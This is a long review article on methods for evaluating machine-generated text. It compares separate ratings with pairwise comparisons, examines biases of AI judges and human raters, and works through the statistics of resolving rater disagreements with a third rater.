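But when workers judged three criteria in one task, agreement on naturalness and overall quality was at most 0.22 under every method. Agreement on informativeness was highest with the six-point scale, at 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the ranking method. The format matters less if the questionnaire's design makes raters more likely to mix up the criteria.

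More recent work with people also favours comparisons. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers judge answers that people and GPT-4o had written from search results. After a correction for unreliable workers, agreement (alpha) averaged 0.41 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings on a four-point scale, although the ratings covered only 47 answers. Comparison didn't help when the answers were too similar. For about a fifth of the pairs, five workers reached no majority on most of the criteria. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and hardly agreed either (0.03).

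Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested how comparison affects judgements of correctness. Professional translators marked each error in a translation and gave it a category and severity. They saw one translation at a time in one format and two side by side in another, and the same three people judged each text in every format. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, the translators marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Rating one text at a time therefore led them to penalise one system for a mistake they overlooked in another.

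Translators also became more consistent across translations they had not seen side by side (from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English). Comparison may have taught them what to look for, but if they had already judged the same translations one at a time, practice could have helped too.

Despite these differences, all the formats Song and colleagues tested gave stable system rankings. Plain magnitude estimates and rankings gave similar results in *RankME*, and the two formats agreed about ChatGPT and BOOST. These results support the expectation in the QCET catalogue that two good evaluations of one criterion should usually agree about which system is better.

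For single pairs of texts, the formats agree much less often. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for the same chatbot responses. They treated the higher-rated response as the rater's choice, and it did not match the pairwise result in 59% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

In most of these mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. People named opposite winners in the two formats in only 14% of all comparisons, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 9%. When people named a winner in both formats, they chose the same one about two thirds of the time. Some of the remaining mismatch would have occurred without a change of format, because people often disagreed with each other when using the same one. In pairwise choices, a fourth person matched the verdict of three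 others only 63% of the time, even when an "equal" answer from just one side counted as half a match.

Neither comparing nor rating consistently favoured style over correctness in Bansal and colleagues' study. In one case they examined, people who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the responses one at a time marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters gave a denser response a higher score but preferred accuracy when comparing.

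Conclusions about systems could still depend on whether people rated or compared the responses. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same chatbot. When people compared these responses with text-davinci-003's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were almost equal, at 4.3 and 5 points.

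### Language models as judges

With AI judges, the results are more mixed. Tripathi and colleagues took whichever of two chatbot responses an AI judge had liked less and told a model to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The judges then switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each response separately.

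In another test, Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether a response followed formatting instructions. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so the right answer was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same score 85–93% of the time when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. Comparing the responses led the judges to treat an irrelevant difference in style as a difference in quality.

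But a judge that gives most texts the same score will also miss differences that matter. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise when a chatbot had appropriately used what it knew about a user. Each of its 403 pairs contained one appropriate response and one with an error. When the judges scored each response separately, the better one scored higher in 63% of pairs and tied in 36%. In direct comparisons, they picked the better response 89% of the time. Comparison helped here because both formats asked about the same criterion, so the difference it revealed was the relevant one.

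A comparison can also produce a winner when there is little reason to prefer either text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges gave pairs of responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The judges still picked winners when they had to choose, but often picked differently when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency is concentrated in close pairs, which often matter least for how systems rank overall. A reversal between two nearly equal responses is therefore less worrying than one between a good response and a bad one.

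### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Psychologists found similar changes in preference long before researchers compared chatbots. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary tended to offer more.

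Hsee explains that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary therefore rely mainly on the cover, while those who see both can compare the numbers of entries and give them more weight.

Hsee tested this explanation with two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw both offered more for the player with better sound, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the player with the larger capacity. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, which let them judge the sound quality of a single player, and the reversal disappeared. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later used the same explanation for reversals in many other studies.

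In the weighted sum described earlier for overall preference, comparing two texts gives more weight to qualities that are hard to judge from one text alone, and these sometimes concern correctness. A summary that leaves out a drug's main side effect may seem fine until the reader sees another that includes it. If two biographies give different birth dates for the same person, a reader who would have accepted either date knows that at least one is wrong.

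In other cases, style is the quality that is hard to judge from one text alone. "Maria pours water from the kettle into a cup" seems adequate on its own, but may look flat beside the sentence about her grandmother's chipped cup. If the mistakes in both texts are already obvious, comparing them does little to help judges find errors and may mainly draw attention to the livelier style. This could explain why comparisons helped the translators find errors but led the AI judges to reward assertiveness.

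Length may also affect ratings and comparisons differently. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with 31 intact dishes and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that people tend to average the parts of something when they judge it alone and add them up when they compare it with something else. By analogy, an extra paragraph that is only fairly good might lower a text's rating but help it win a comparison.

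These experiments used products and CVs, so it is still a hypothesis that their results apply to generated text. The effect is probably weaker in text evaluations, because raters usually score many texts and soon learn what is typical. BOOST's raters scored sentences in groups of five, which may be one reason the two formats agreed. However, the crowdworkers in the study by Karpinska and colleagues rated GPT-2's stories more harshly when they saw human stories alongside them, as Hsee's explanation would predict.

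Evaluators who need separate ratings could use Hsee's remedy and show raters examples from across the scale before they begin. A rater who has seen a dull sentence and a vivid one can judge how lively the next sentence is without another text beside it. The examples would also help raters use the scale in similar ways, which would make their average rating more meaningful.

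## Why plausible but unremarkable text is rated correct and not preferred

One of the human references in the BOOST experiment is "The car drove through the snow", which has no mistakes for a rater to mark but little for a reader to enjoy. Plain sentences like this can score well on correctness and badly on preference because they easily reach the top of the correctness scale, and any detail that might make them more appealing could be a mistake.

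### The ceiling on correctness

On a four-point commonsense scale, a rater would give "Maria pours water from the kettle into a cup" a 4 because nothing is wrong with it. A more charming sentence with no mistakes would also get a 4, the highest score. If raters use the scale strictly, only mistakes can separate two systems, so a system that writes only safe sentences can't score lower than another system on correctness.

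Suppose a safe system and a lively system each write 100 sentences, which are scored for correctness. All the safe sentences score 4. Of the lively sentences, 80 score 4, and the other 20 contain a small mistake and score 3. The safe system therefore has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.8. But if raters prefer the lively sentence whenever it has no mistake, and half the time when it has one, the lively system wins 90 of the 100 preference comparisons.

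Many real ratings are at the top of the scale. ChatGPT's sentences on the CSK-PN test set averaged 3.49 for commonsense, which is possible only if at least 49% of the individual ratings were 4s. Two sentences rated 4 may still differ greatly in how interesting they are, and in the weighted-sum model of preference that difference can decide which one the rater prefers.

### The risk of adding detail

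If the ceiling on correctness scores were the only cause, the two systems would tie on correctness. The safe system scores higher because the lively one makes more mistakes, which may happen even if both are equally careful.

If each claim in a text has a 97% chance of being right, a text with one claim is entirely correct 97% of the time. A text with ten claims is entirely correct only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), assuming errors occur independently. The shorter text therefore has a large advantage when evaluators judge whether the whole text is correct. If they instead measure the share of claims that are correct, both texts score 97% on average.

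Errors in real texts are rarely independent. A writer who has the wrong hotel in mind will probably get its address, price and opening date wrong together. This clustering leaves more of the ten-claim texts free of errors, up to 97% if the ten claims in a text are always all right or all wrong. But detailed claims are often more likely to be wrong than vague ones. For example, "The café opens in the morning" is true in many cases where "The café opens at 8:15" is false.

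Details in an invented scene can't be false in this way, but they can clash with common sense. They can also help a sentence make sense. For example, wearing sunglasses at night seems odd until BOOST's sentence mentions the lights of an approaching car. Raters using the commonsense scale in that experiment were also told to mark down sentences that were too general. Adding detail is therefore a risk on average, but some details help even on a correctness scale.

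### Grice's maxims

In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Paul Grice described a similar tension in conversation. He argued that people expect each other to follow four maxims when they talk. The maxim of *quality* is to be truthful and not to say things without evidence. The maxim of *quantity* is to give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. The other two concern relevance and clarity.

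Khayrallah and Sedoc (2021) apply Grice's maxims to chatbots in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*. If a user asks what colour grass is, "Grass is purple" breaks the maxim of quality. "I don't know" breaks the maxim of quantity if the chatbot could have given a better answer.

Grice pointed out that the maxims of quality and quantity can conflict. In one of his examples, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be useful, but a speaker who doesn't know the town can't say more without guessing. A rater asked only about correctness checks for quality and ignores quantity, so they rate the vague answer fully correct. A rater asked which answer they prefer can also consider how useful each answer is.

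Grice's maxims explain dullness in chatbot replies better than in CommonGen sentences. The CommonGen task is to write a simple sentence about an everyday scene, and "The car drove through the snow" gives all the information required. The sentence isn't interesting, but none of the maxims requires it to be. Khayrallah and Sedoc similarly treat interestingness as something people may want from a conversation in addition to cooperation.

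### A chatbot that says only "I don't know" and "ok"

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google, showed early on that bland text does well on a correctness question. It introduced a chatbot called Meena and a way of evaluating it. Crowdworkers first judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation. A reply failed if it seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

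To show why this question was not enough, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They compared it with DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that writes its own replies, on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations. Crowdworkers judged 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible and 62% of DialoGPT's.

The researchers therefore also asked crowdworkers whether each reply that made sense was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is not specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but a reply about being a fan of Roger Federer is specific. Replies that made no sense automatically counted as not specific, so detailed nonsense did not raise a chatbot's score. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the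 percentage that were specific.

| Who replied | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

The second question reversed the ranking of the two chatbots. Crowdworkers also answered it less consistently. For different versions of Meena, they agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply was sensible and 66% on whether it was specific (alphas of 0.42 and 0.30). In pilot studies, Adiwardana and colleagues found that more subjective questions lowered agreement and that further questions added no information.

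The study shows that bland replies do well on a correctness question, but it doesn't show that people dislike them, because nobody chose which reply they preferred. In a separate test, crowdworkers judged whether replies were human-like, and their answers correlated closely with the SSA across chatbots. But people also gave unspecific replies about 31% of the time, so a reply can be both bland and human.

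Specific replies aren't always interesting, as when someone answers a question about office furniture with "I own four grey filing cabinets." When Google researchers evaluated LaMDA, a later chatbot, in 2022, they added a third question about whether a reply was interesting, for example because it was witty or likely to arouse curiosity. Generic replies can be appealing. Volunteers who talked to the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce for the Meena study found a fun personality in its generic replies, although crowdworkers judged only 17% of its replies specific.

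Adiwardana and colleagues also describe how a chatbot's temperature setting, which controls how often it picks less likely words, creates a trade-off between safety and detail. A low temperature favours common words, which are safer but less specific. A high temperature brings in rarer words, such as relevant names, but may also bring in more wrong words.

A better model can be both more correct and more specific. Across versions of Meena, sensibleness and specificity rose together as the model got better at predicting what people would say next. The trade-off between correctness and detail therefore applies to a system of a given ability, and a more capable system may be able to add detail with little loss of correctness.

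### A case where the duller chatbot did slightly better

Khayrallah and Sedoc's results don't fit the idea that people prefer lively text whenever it is reasonably correct, under which a more interesting chatbot should beat a more coherent one. They trained some chatbots on conversations written for learners of English, and others on a version of those conversations from which another team's method had removed many generic lines. Crowdworkers then rated the chatbots' replies to 100 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

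The best chatbot trained on the full data scored 3.8 for coherence and 2.7 for interestingness, while its counterpart trained on filtered data scored 3.1 and 3.3. As with ChatGPT and BOOST, each system did better on one criterion. In head-to-head comparisons on 480 prompts, raters preferred the more coherent but duller chatbot 42.4% of the time and the more interesting one 38.5% of the time, with the rest ties. If there was one judgement for each prompt, a gap this small could easily be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that neither chatbot clearly won.

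The weighted-sum model predicts a roughly even result here. The duller chatbot led by 0.7 points on coherence and trailed by 0.6 on interestingness, and it was also more fluent. Both chatbots scored well below the 4.6 that human-written replies received for coherence, so many of their replies must have had faults that raters could see. Interest is more likely to decide a comparison when both texts make sense.

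### Evidence that raters favour typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) raise a more direct challenge in *Verbalized Sampling*, arguing that people favour typical text even when correctness is equal. They expected this from several findings in psychology, including that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

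Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not yet trained to be helpful assistants. A base model assigns high probability to wording that resembles what people usually write. The researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot responses that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating.

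When one response was a standard deviation more typical than the other, its chance of being rated more helpful rose from 50% to about 59%. The result was nearly the same with two base models. It also held across all 28,283 pairs after the researchers adjusted for differences in correctness.

They then looked at 2,500 pairs from each of four other collections. The preferred response was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the collection and the base model. This is weaker evidence, because these pairs were not matched for correctness and the preferences in one collection came from GPT-4 instead of people.

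A slight preference for typical text can have large effects when developers train a model on it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, if several responses are equally good, training changes their probabilities as follows:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose a base model produces three jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and raters find them equally funny. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The trained model therefore produces the most typical joke more often and the other two less often.

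In a more extreme example from the paper, a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same pun about a fork in the road every time. The researchers also measured how varied a model's poems were at successive stages of training. On a scale where 100% is the most varied, the poems scored 20.8% before preference training and 10.8% after it. This loss is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce text that is more varied than the human text they are meant to match.

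### How both findings could be true

BOOST's raters complained that ChatGPT's sentences were too ordinary, while HelpSteer's raters favoured ordinary text. No study has tested the two findings together, so the following explanations are conjectures.

One difference between the tasks is that HelpSteer's raters judged how helpful a response was. Someone who wants help with a letter or an explanation of a tax form may welcome a conventional answer, because it is easy to follow and contains what they expected. A sentence about a dog and a frisbee has no such practical use, so a rater who is asked how much they like it has little to judge it by except whether it is interesting.

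Repetition could also matter, since a rater may enjoy the pun about the fork in the road at first but find it tiresome by the fifth time. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, give an example of four correct sentences that all describe a couple walking their dog in the park, in different word orders. A rater could reasonably score the first one well and be bored by the fourth. BOOST's raters read sentences in groups of five on the same topic, and many probably read several groups.

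If repetition is the cause, the two findings may be connected. Raters who compare one pair at a time may slightly favour the more typical response. Training on thousands of those choices could then produce a model whose responses are all typical, and people who read many of them would find them dull. This could have happened to ChatGPT, which had been trained on human feedback, but the BOOST study can't show whether it did. Researchers could test the idea by asking some raters to judge a single pair and others to judge fifty, and checking whether the preference for typical text weakens.

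Typical wording is also different from dull content, as three sentences about Maria's kettle show:

- "Maria pours water from the kettle into a cup" describes an ordinary event in ordinary words.
- "Maria pours warm water from the kettle over the frozen lock" describes a less common event in ordinary words.
- "Maria decants heated water from the kettle into a drinking vessel" describes an ordinary event in odd words.

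A base model would probably assign the second and third sentences lower probability than the first. A reader might prefer the second to the first, and the first to the third. If most of the unlikely text in HelpSteer resembles the third sentence, raters could favour typical text there and still enjoy reading about an unusual event.

This points to a weakness in the typicality study, which uses the correctness rating as the true quality of a response. Anything else that makes a response both better and more predictable, such as clear organisation, would therefore look like a bias towards typical text. Length might have a similar effect, since later words are often easier for a base model to predict because it has more context, and people sometimes prefer longer responses. The analysis of matched pairs didn't adjust for either, so some of the apparent bias may be a sensible preference for clear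 writing.

### Novelty and liking

Around 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed more generally that people like moderately novel things best, because they find very familiar things boring and very novel ones confusing or unpleasant. On a graph, liking would therefore rise with novelty to a peak and then fall, in an upside-down U.

An invented formula shows how this could reconcile the findings. Let novelty, n, run from 0 to 10, and let liking be 25 − (n − 5)², which peaks at 25 when n is 5. If two texts have novelties of 8 and 6, readers like the more typical one better, by 24 to 16. If the novelties are 4 and 2, readers with the same taste like the more novel one better, again by 24 to 16. HelpSteer's responses might mostly have novelty above the peak, where unusual text is often confusing, and CommonGen's short, simple sentences might mostly fall below it.

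Nobody has shown that the two sets of texts lie on opposite sides of a peak. The account is also too easy to fit to results after the fact, because whichever text wins, one can say that the other was too familiar or too strange. Later experiments on art and other stimuli gave Berlyne's theory mixed support, and in some of them people preferred the most typical examples.

The theory would be more useful if researchers measured novelty first and then predicted which text people would like. They could run a first test on HelpSteer. Zhang and colleagues estimated a single weight for typicality, which can show whether liking rises or falls with typicality on average, but not whether it peaks. Adding a squared term for each response's typicality would allow the estimated curve to bend.

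### Creative writing with the errors removed

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to isolate the qualities that distinguish two texts when neither contains obvious errors. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, in genres from poems and scripts to advertisements and product manuals.

Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to creative work good enough to publish, a 2 to competent but predictable work, and a 1 to work that followed a rigid formula. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point. In English, the median scores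 were 3 for the better text and 2 for the other, so a typical pair contained one creative text and one competent but predictable text.

The researchers then asked AI systems to pick the better text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Type of AI system | Number tested | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General language models as judges | 14 | 53.9% |
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.7% |
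| Reward models that reason in writing first | 3 | about 65% |

One of the reasoning reward models got the best result, 81.8% on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two reasoning reward models did much worse. Written reasoning didn't guarantee a high score among the general models either, as OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

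Accuracy also varied widely between genres. On English poems, every general model scored at least 50%, and the best reached 80%. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 scored below 50%, and three picked the better script only 17.4% of the time. The percentages suggest there were only about 23 script pairs, so each score is imprecise. But models guessing at random would be unlikely to fall below 50% so consistently. They may have favoured something in the scripts that the annotators disliked.

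The test shows that these AI systems had trouble recognising what the annotators valued once obvious errors were gone. It is weaker evidence of what people prefer, because the annotators were instructed to score original work above predictable work. A reader who wants a clear product manual might prefer a predictable one. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so length may have had some effect on the results. Two of the four score-only reward models also have identical results in seven of the eight English genres, which looks like a copying error.

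### Proofs that are all correct

Mathematics allows a stricter separation of correctness from preference, because a proof either establishes its result or doesn't. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared proofs by 13 leading language models on 382 competition problems, pairing two models on a problem only if both had solved it correctly. An AI judge checked each final answer and whether the argument was complete. Its verdicts were right on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions.

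AI systems then assessed the correct proofs in five ways. To measure conciseness, the researchers had a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, then compared the two lengths. They also measured how far a proof avoided heavy calculation, how easy its ideas were to follow, how many different approaches a model found, and how well it could use an assigned method.

Models with similar accuracy wrote very different proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 72.0% of the problems and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 71.2%, but their ratings imply that DeepSeek's proof would be more concise in about 98% of comparisons. Across the 13 models, four of the five measures had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 with accuracy, which are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The fifth measure, the ability to use a requested method, had a correlation of 0.89, but it counted only if the resulting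 proof was correct.

These measures describe how proofs differ, and the study didn't ask readers which proofs they liked. Petrov and colleagues say that for four of the five measures, neither a higher nor a lower value is always better. An expert may want the shortest proof, while a student may need the steps that the expert would skip.

When the researchers included incorrect proofs in the comparisons, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell, and 26 of the 32 ratings for the other eight rose. Wrong proofs often looked simple and elegant because they left out the difficult part. An evaluator who asked only about elegance would therefore have rewarded some models for incorrect proofs.

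The argument that extra detail endangers correctness also applies less well to proofs. An extra detail in a sentence about Maria's kettle is one more thing that could be wrong, but a missing step in a proof is itself a mistake. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be as brief as possible, accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because the models skipped necessary steps or stated them without justification.

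## What a third rater settles when two disagree

If two raters disagree about whether a proof skips a necessary step, one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about which of two proofs they prefer, both may be answering the question properly. Evaluators often treat the two kinds of disagreement alike and ask a third person to settle them, which is called adjudication.

### Two possible answers

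In the usual procedure, two raters answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, a third rater answers independently, and that answer becomes the label.

When a question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a sentence contains a mistake, adding a third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same label as asking three raters and taking the majority. If the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority. The procedure is cheaper because the evaluator pays for a third rater only when that vote decides the label.

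If each rater is right with probability p, and raters make their mistakes independently, the label is right in two cases. Either the first two are both right, or exactly one of them is right and so is the third:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p = p²(3 − 2p)

mean number of raters = 2 + 2p(1 − p)

If each rater independently has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, the final labels are right 78% of the time, and each text needs 2.42 raters on average. The first two raters agree on 58% of the texts, and those labels are right 84% of the time (0.49 divided by 0.58). The third rater decides the other 42% and is right 70% of the time. Labels decided by a third rater are therefore less certain than those the first two agreed on, even if a paper calls them final.

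Asking two people and tossing a coin when they disagree would give the right answer only 70% of the time, no better than asking one person. The whole gain comes from the third rater, so it makes sense to choose that person carefully. Even a third rater who never made a mistake would raise the accuracy only to 91%, because in the other 9% of cases the first two agree on the wrong answer and nobody asks the third.

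### Mistakes that raters share

Raters' mistakes are often not independent, because a text that misleads one person tends to mislead the next. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time about three quarters of the texts and 10% of the time about the rest, which are deceptive, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Compared with raters of the same accuracy whose mistakes are independent, the first two agree more often (on 82% of the texts instead of 58%), but the labels are less accurate after a third rater settles the disagreements (74% instead of 78%).

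Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found that raters often missed the same errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers first checked 1,741 sections of text for factual errors. They disagreed about 402 sections and agreed on an error in only six. GPT-5 then found possible errors in 389 sections that the raters had passed. Medical experts and, separately, fact-checkers reviewed all the doubtful sections and confirmed errors in most of them. By these verdicts, a single first-round rater had found only about a fifth of the errors. A rule that called in a third person only after a disagreement would not have sent the 389 sections flagged by GPT-5 for review.

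The true share may be higher than a fifth. The reviewers saw comments from GPT-5 and the first raters, which could have persuaded them, and they sometimes counted faults, such as bad citations, that the first raters had not been told to check. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, which would not have shown up with only one reviewer per section. Two medical experts judging the same section gave different verdicts 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers did so 33% of the time.

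### Three possible answers

Using a third rater to settle a disagreement is no longer equivalent to taking a majority vote when raters can also answer "same". *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two sentences written from the words *jump*, *pool* and *swimsuit*. Sentence A is "A girl in a swimsuit jumps into a pool." Sentence B is "Jumping into a swimming pool without a swimsuit is a bad idea." The researchers consider them equally suitable, but one rater might like A's simple scene, another might find B funnier, and a third might have no preference.

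The result then depends on the rule and on the order in which the evaluator asks these three people.

| First two answers | Third answer | If the third rater decides alone | If a majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | same | Tie | No result |
| A, same | B | B wins | No result |
| B, same | A | A wins | No result |

Three-way splits can be common. If half of all raters prefer A, 30% prefer B and 20% answer "same", the first two raters differ on 62% of pairs. In 29% of those cases, the third agrees with neither.

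Tian and colleagues gave the third rater the final verdict in the BOOST comparisons, but they don't say whether that rater could choose an answer that neither of the first two had given. In *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a collection of grammatically analysed sentences, a third annotator normally chose between the two existing analyses but could also substitute another and correct mistakes that both earlier annotators had missed. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three crowdworkers labelled each item, and a senior researcher decided the 4.2% of items on which they gave three different answers.

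In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. Three annotators judged each pair. When the researchers analysed the majority view, they excluded pairs that received three different answers. That is reasonable for studying majorities, but an evaluator who did the same before reporting a win rate would discard some of the most divisive texts.

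Ten of these annotators answered both questions, and those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). The number of ties in an evaluation can therefore depend on how often the third rater tends to choose "neutral".

### A language model as the third rater

The third rater can be a language model. *PEACOK* (2023) describes a collection of about 100,000 everyday facts about kinds of people, such as "waiters get tips from customers". Two crowdworkers classified each fact as a characteristic, a routine, a goal or an experience, or rejected it. When they disagreed, the researchers added a vote from InstructGPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and took the majority.

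The model settled about 73% of the 41,161 disagreements over this classification. In the other 27%, its answer matched neither worker's, and the researchers labelled the fact "Controversial". The model settled every disagreement on two further questions, but these had only two possible answers. Even a random answer would have matched one of the two workers, so the share of disagreements resolved doesn't measure quality.

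To measure quality, two experts from the research group reclassified 825 of the facts without seeing the earlier labels. When two workers had disagreed and the model's label matched one of theirs, that label agreed with the experts' 85% of the time. But the model alone scored only about 60% on a measure that weights each class equally.

A weak rater may settle disagreements so well because most of its mistakes match neither worker's answer, so they don't create a wrong majority. Suppose one of the two workers is right, and the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of the four wrong answers 10% of the time. Its answer then matches the correct worker's in 60% of disagreements, the mistaken worker's in 10%, and neither in 30%. When it does settle a disagreement, it is right six times out of seven, or 86% of the time. With only two possible answers, any mistake by the model gives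 the mistaken worker a majority.

A current model would be more accurate, but any single model used as the third rater may still bring the same bias to thousands of disagreements, whereas human raters have different blind spots.

### Disagreements about taste

For preference, p is the share of people who prefer a system's text rather than a rater's accuracy. Suppose that on every pair of texts, 60% of people prefer system A's text and 40% prefer system B's. If two raters judge each pair and a third decides when they disagree, A wins 0.6² × (3 − 1.2), or about 65% of the pairs, which is more than the 60% of people who prefer its text.

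Adding raters makes the exaggeration worse. When five raters vote on each pair, A wins 68% of the pairs, and when 101 vote, it wins about 98%. These figures are correct if the question is which text most people prefer, because a larger group is more likely to pick the majority's favourite. But they mislead a reader who takes 98% to mean that nearly everyone prefers A.

Raters who never disagree can produce a similar win rate. If everyone prefers A's text on the same 65% of pairs and B's on the rest, A wins 65%. The share of pairs that went to a third rater would distinguish the two cases, since it is 48% when taste is split 60–40 on every pair and zero when everyone agrees.

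People don't always agree with themselves, either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and the percentages are rough because there were so few participants.

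This inconsistency means that two people can disagree even if they have the same taste. Suppose someone picks their usual favourite with probability q each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 68% when q is 0.8. Two people with the same favourites and the same q would therefore disagree on 32% of pairs. A third rater helps here because the first two share a favourite, and the procedure selects it 90% of the time. Raters in the study by Boubdir and colleagues agreed with one another about 70% of the time, close to the 68% calculated here. The tasks differed, so the two figures can't show how much of that disagreement was inconsistency and how much was taste.

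### Why people prefer different texts

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two large collections of judgements about chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. Excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

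The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

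In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what a server does, while the other acts as one and shows the prompt where a user would type a command. A rater's choice depends on what they think the user wanted, and a third rater can only add another guess about that.

Errors were a likely cause of disagreement in a minority of the pairs, and in those a third rater could find that someone had overlooked something. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the raters, and three of them agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but style and unclear requests were common enough causes that evaluators shouldn't assume the outvoted rater made a mistake.

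### Methods that suit errors

When there is a right answer, the simplest way to improve on the basic procedure is to use more raters and take the majority label. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the majority label is right 84% of the time with five raters, compared with 78% with three. Adding raters doesn't help with deceptive texts, on which most raters make the same mistake.

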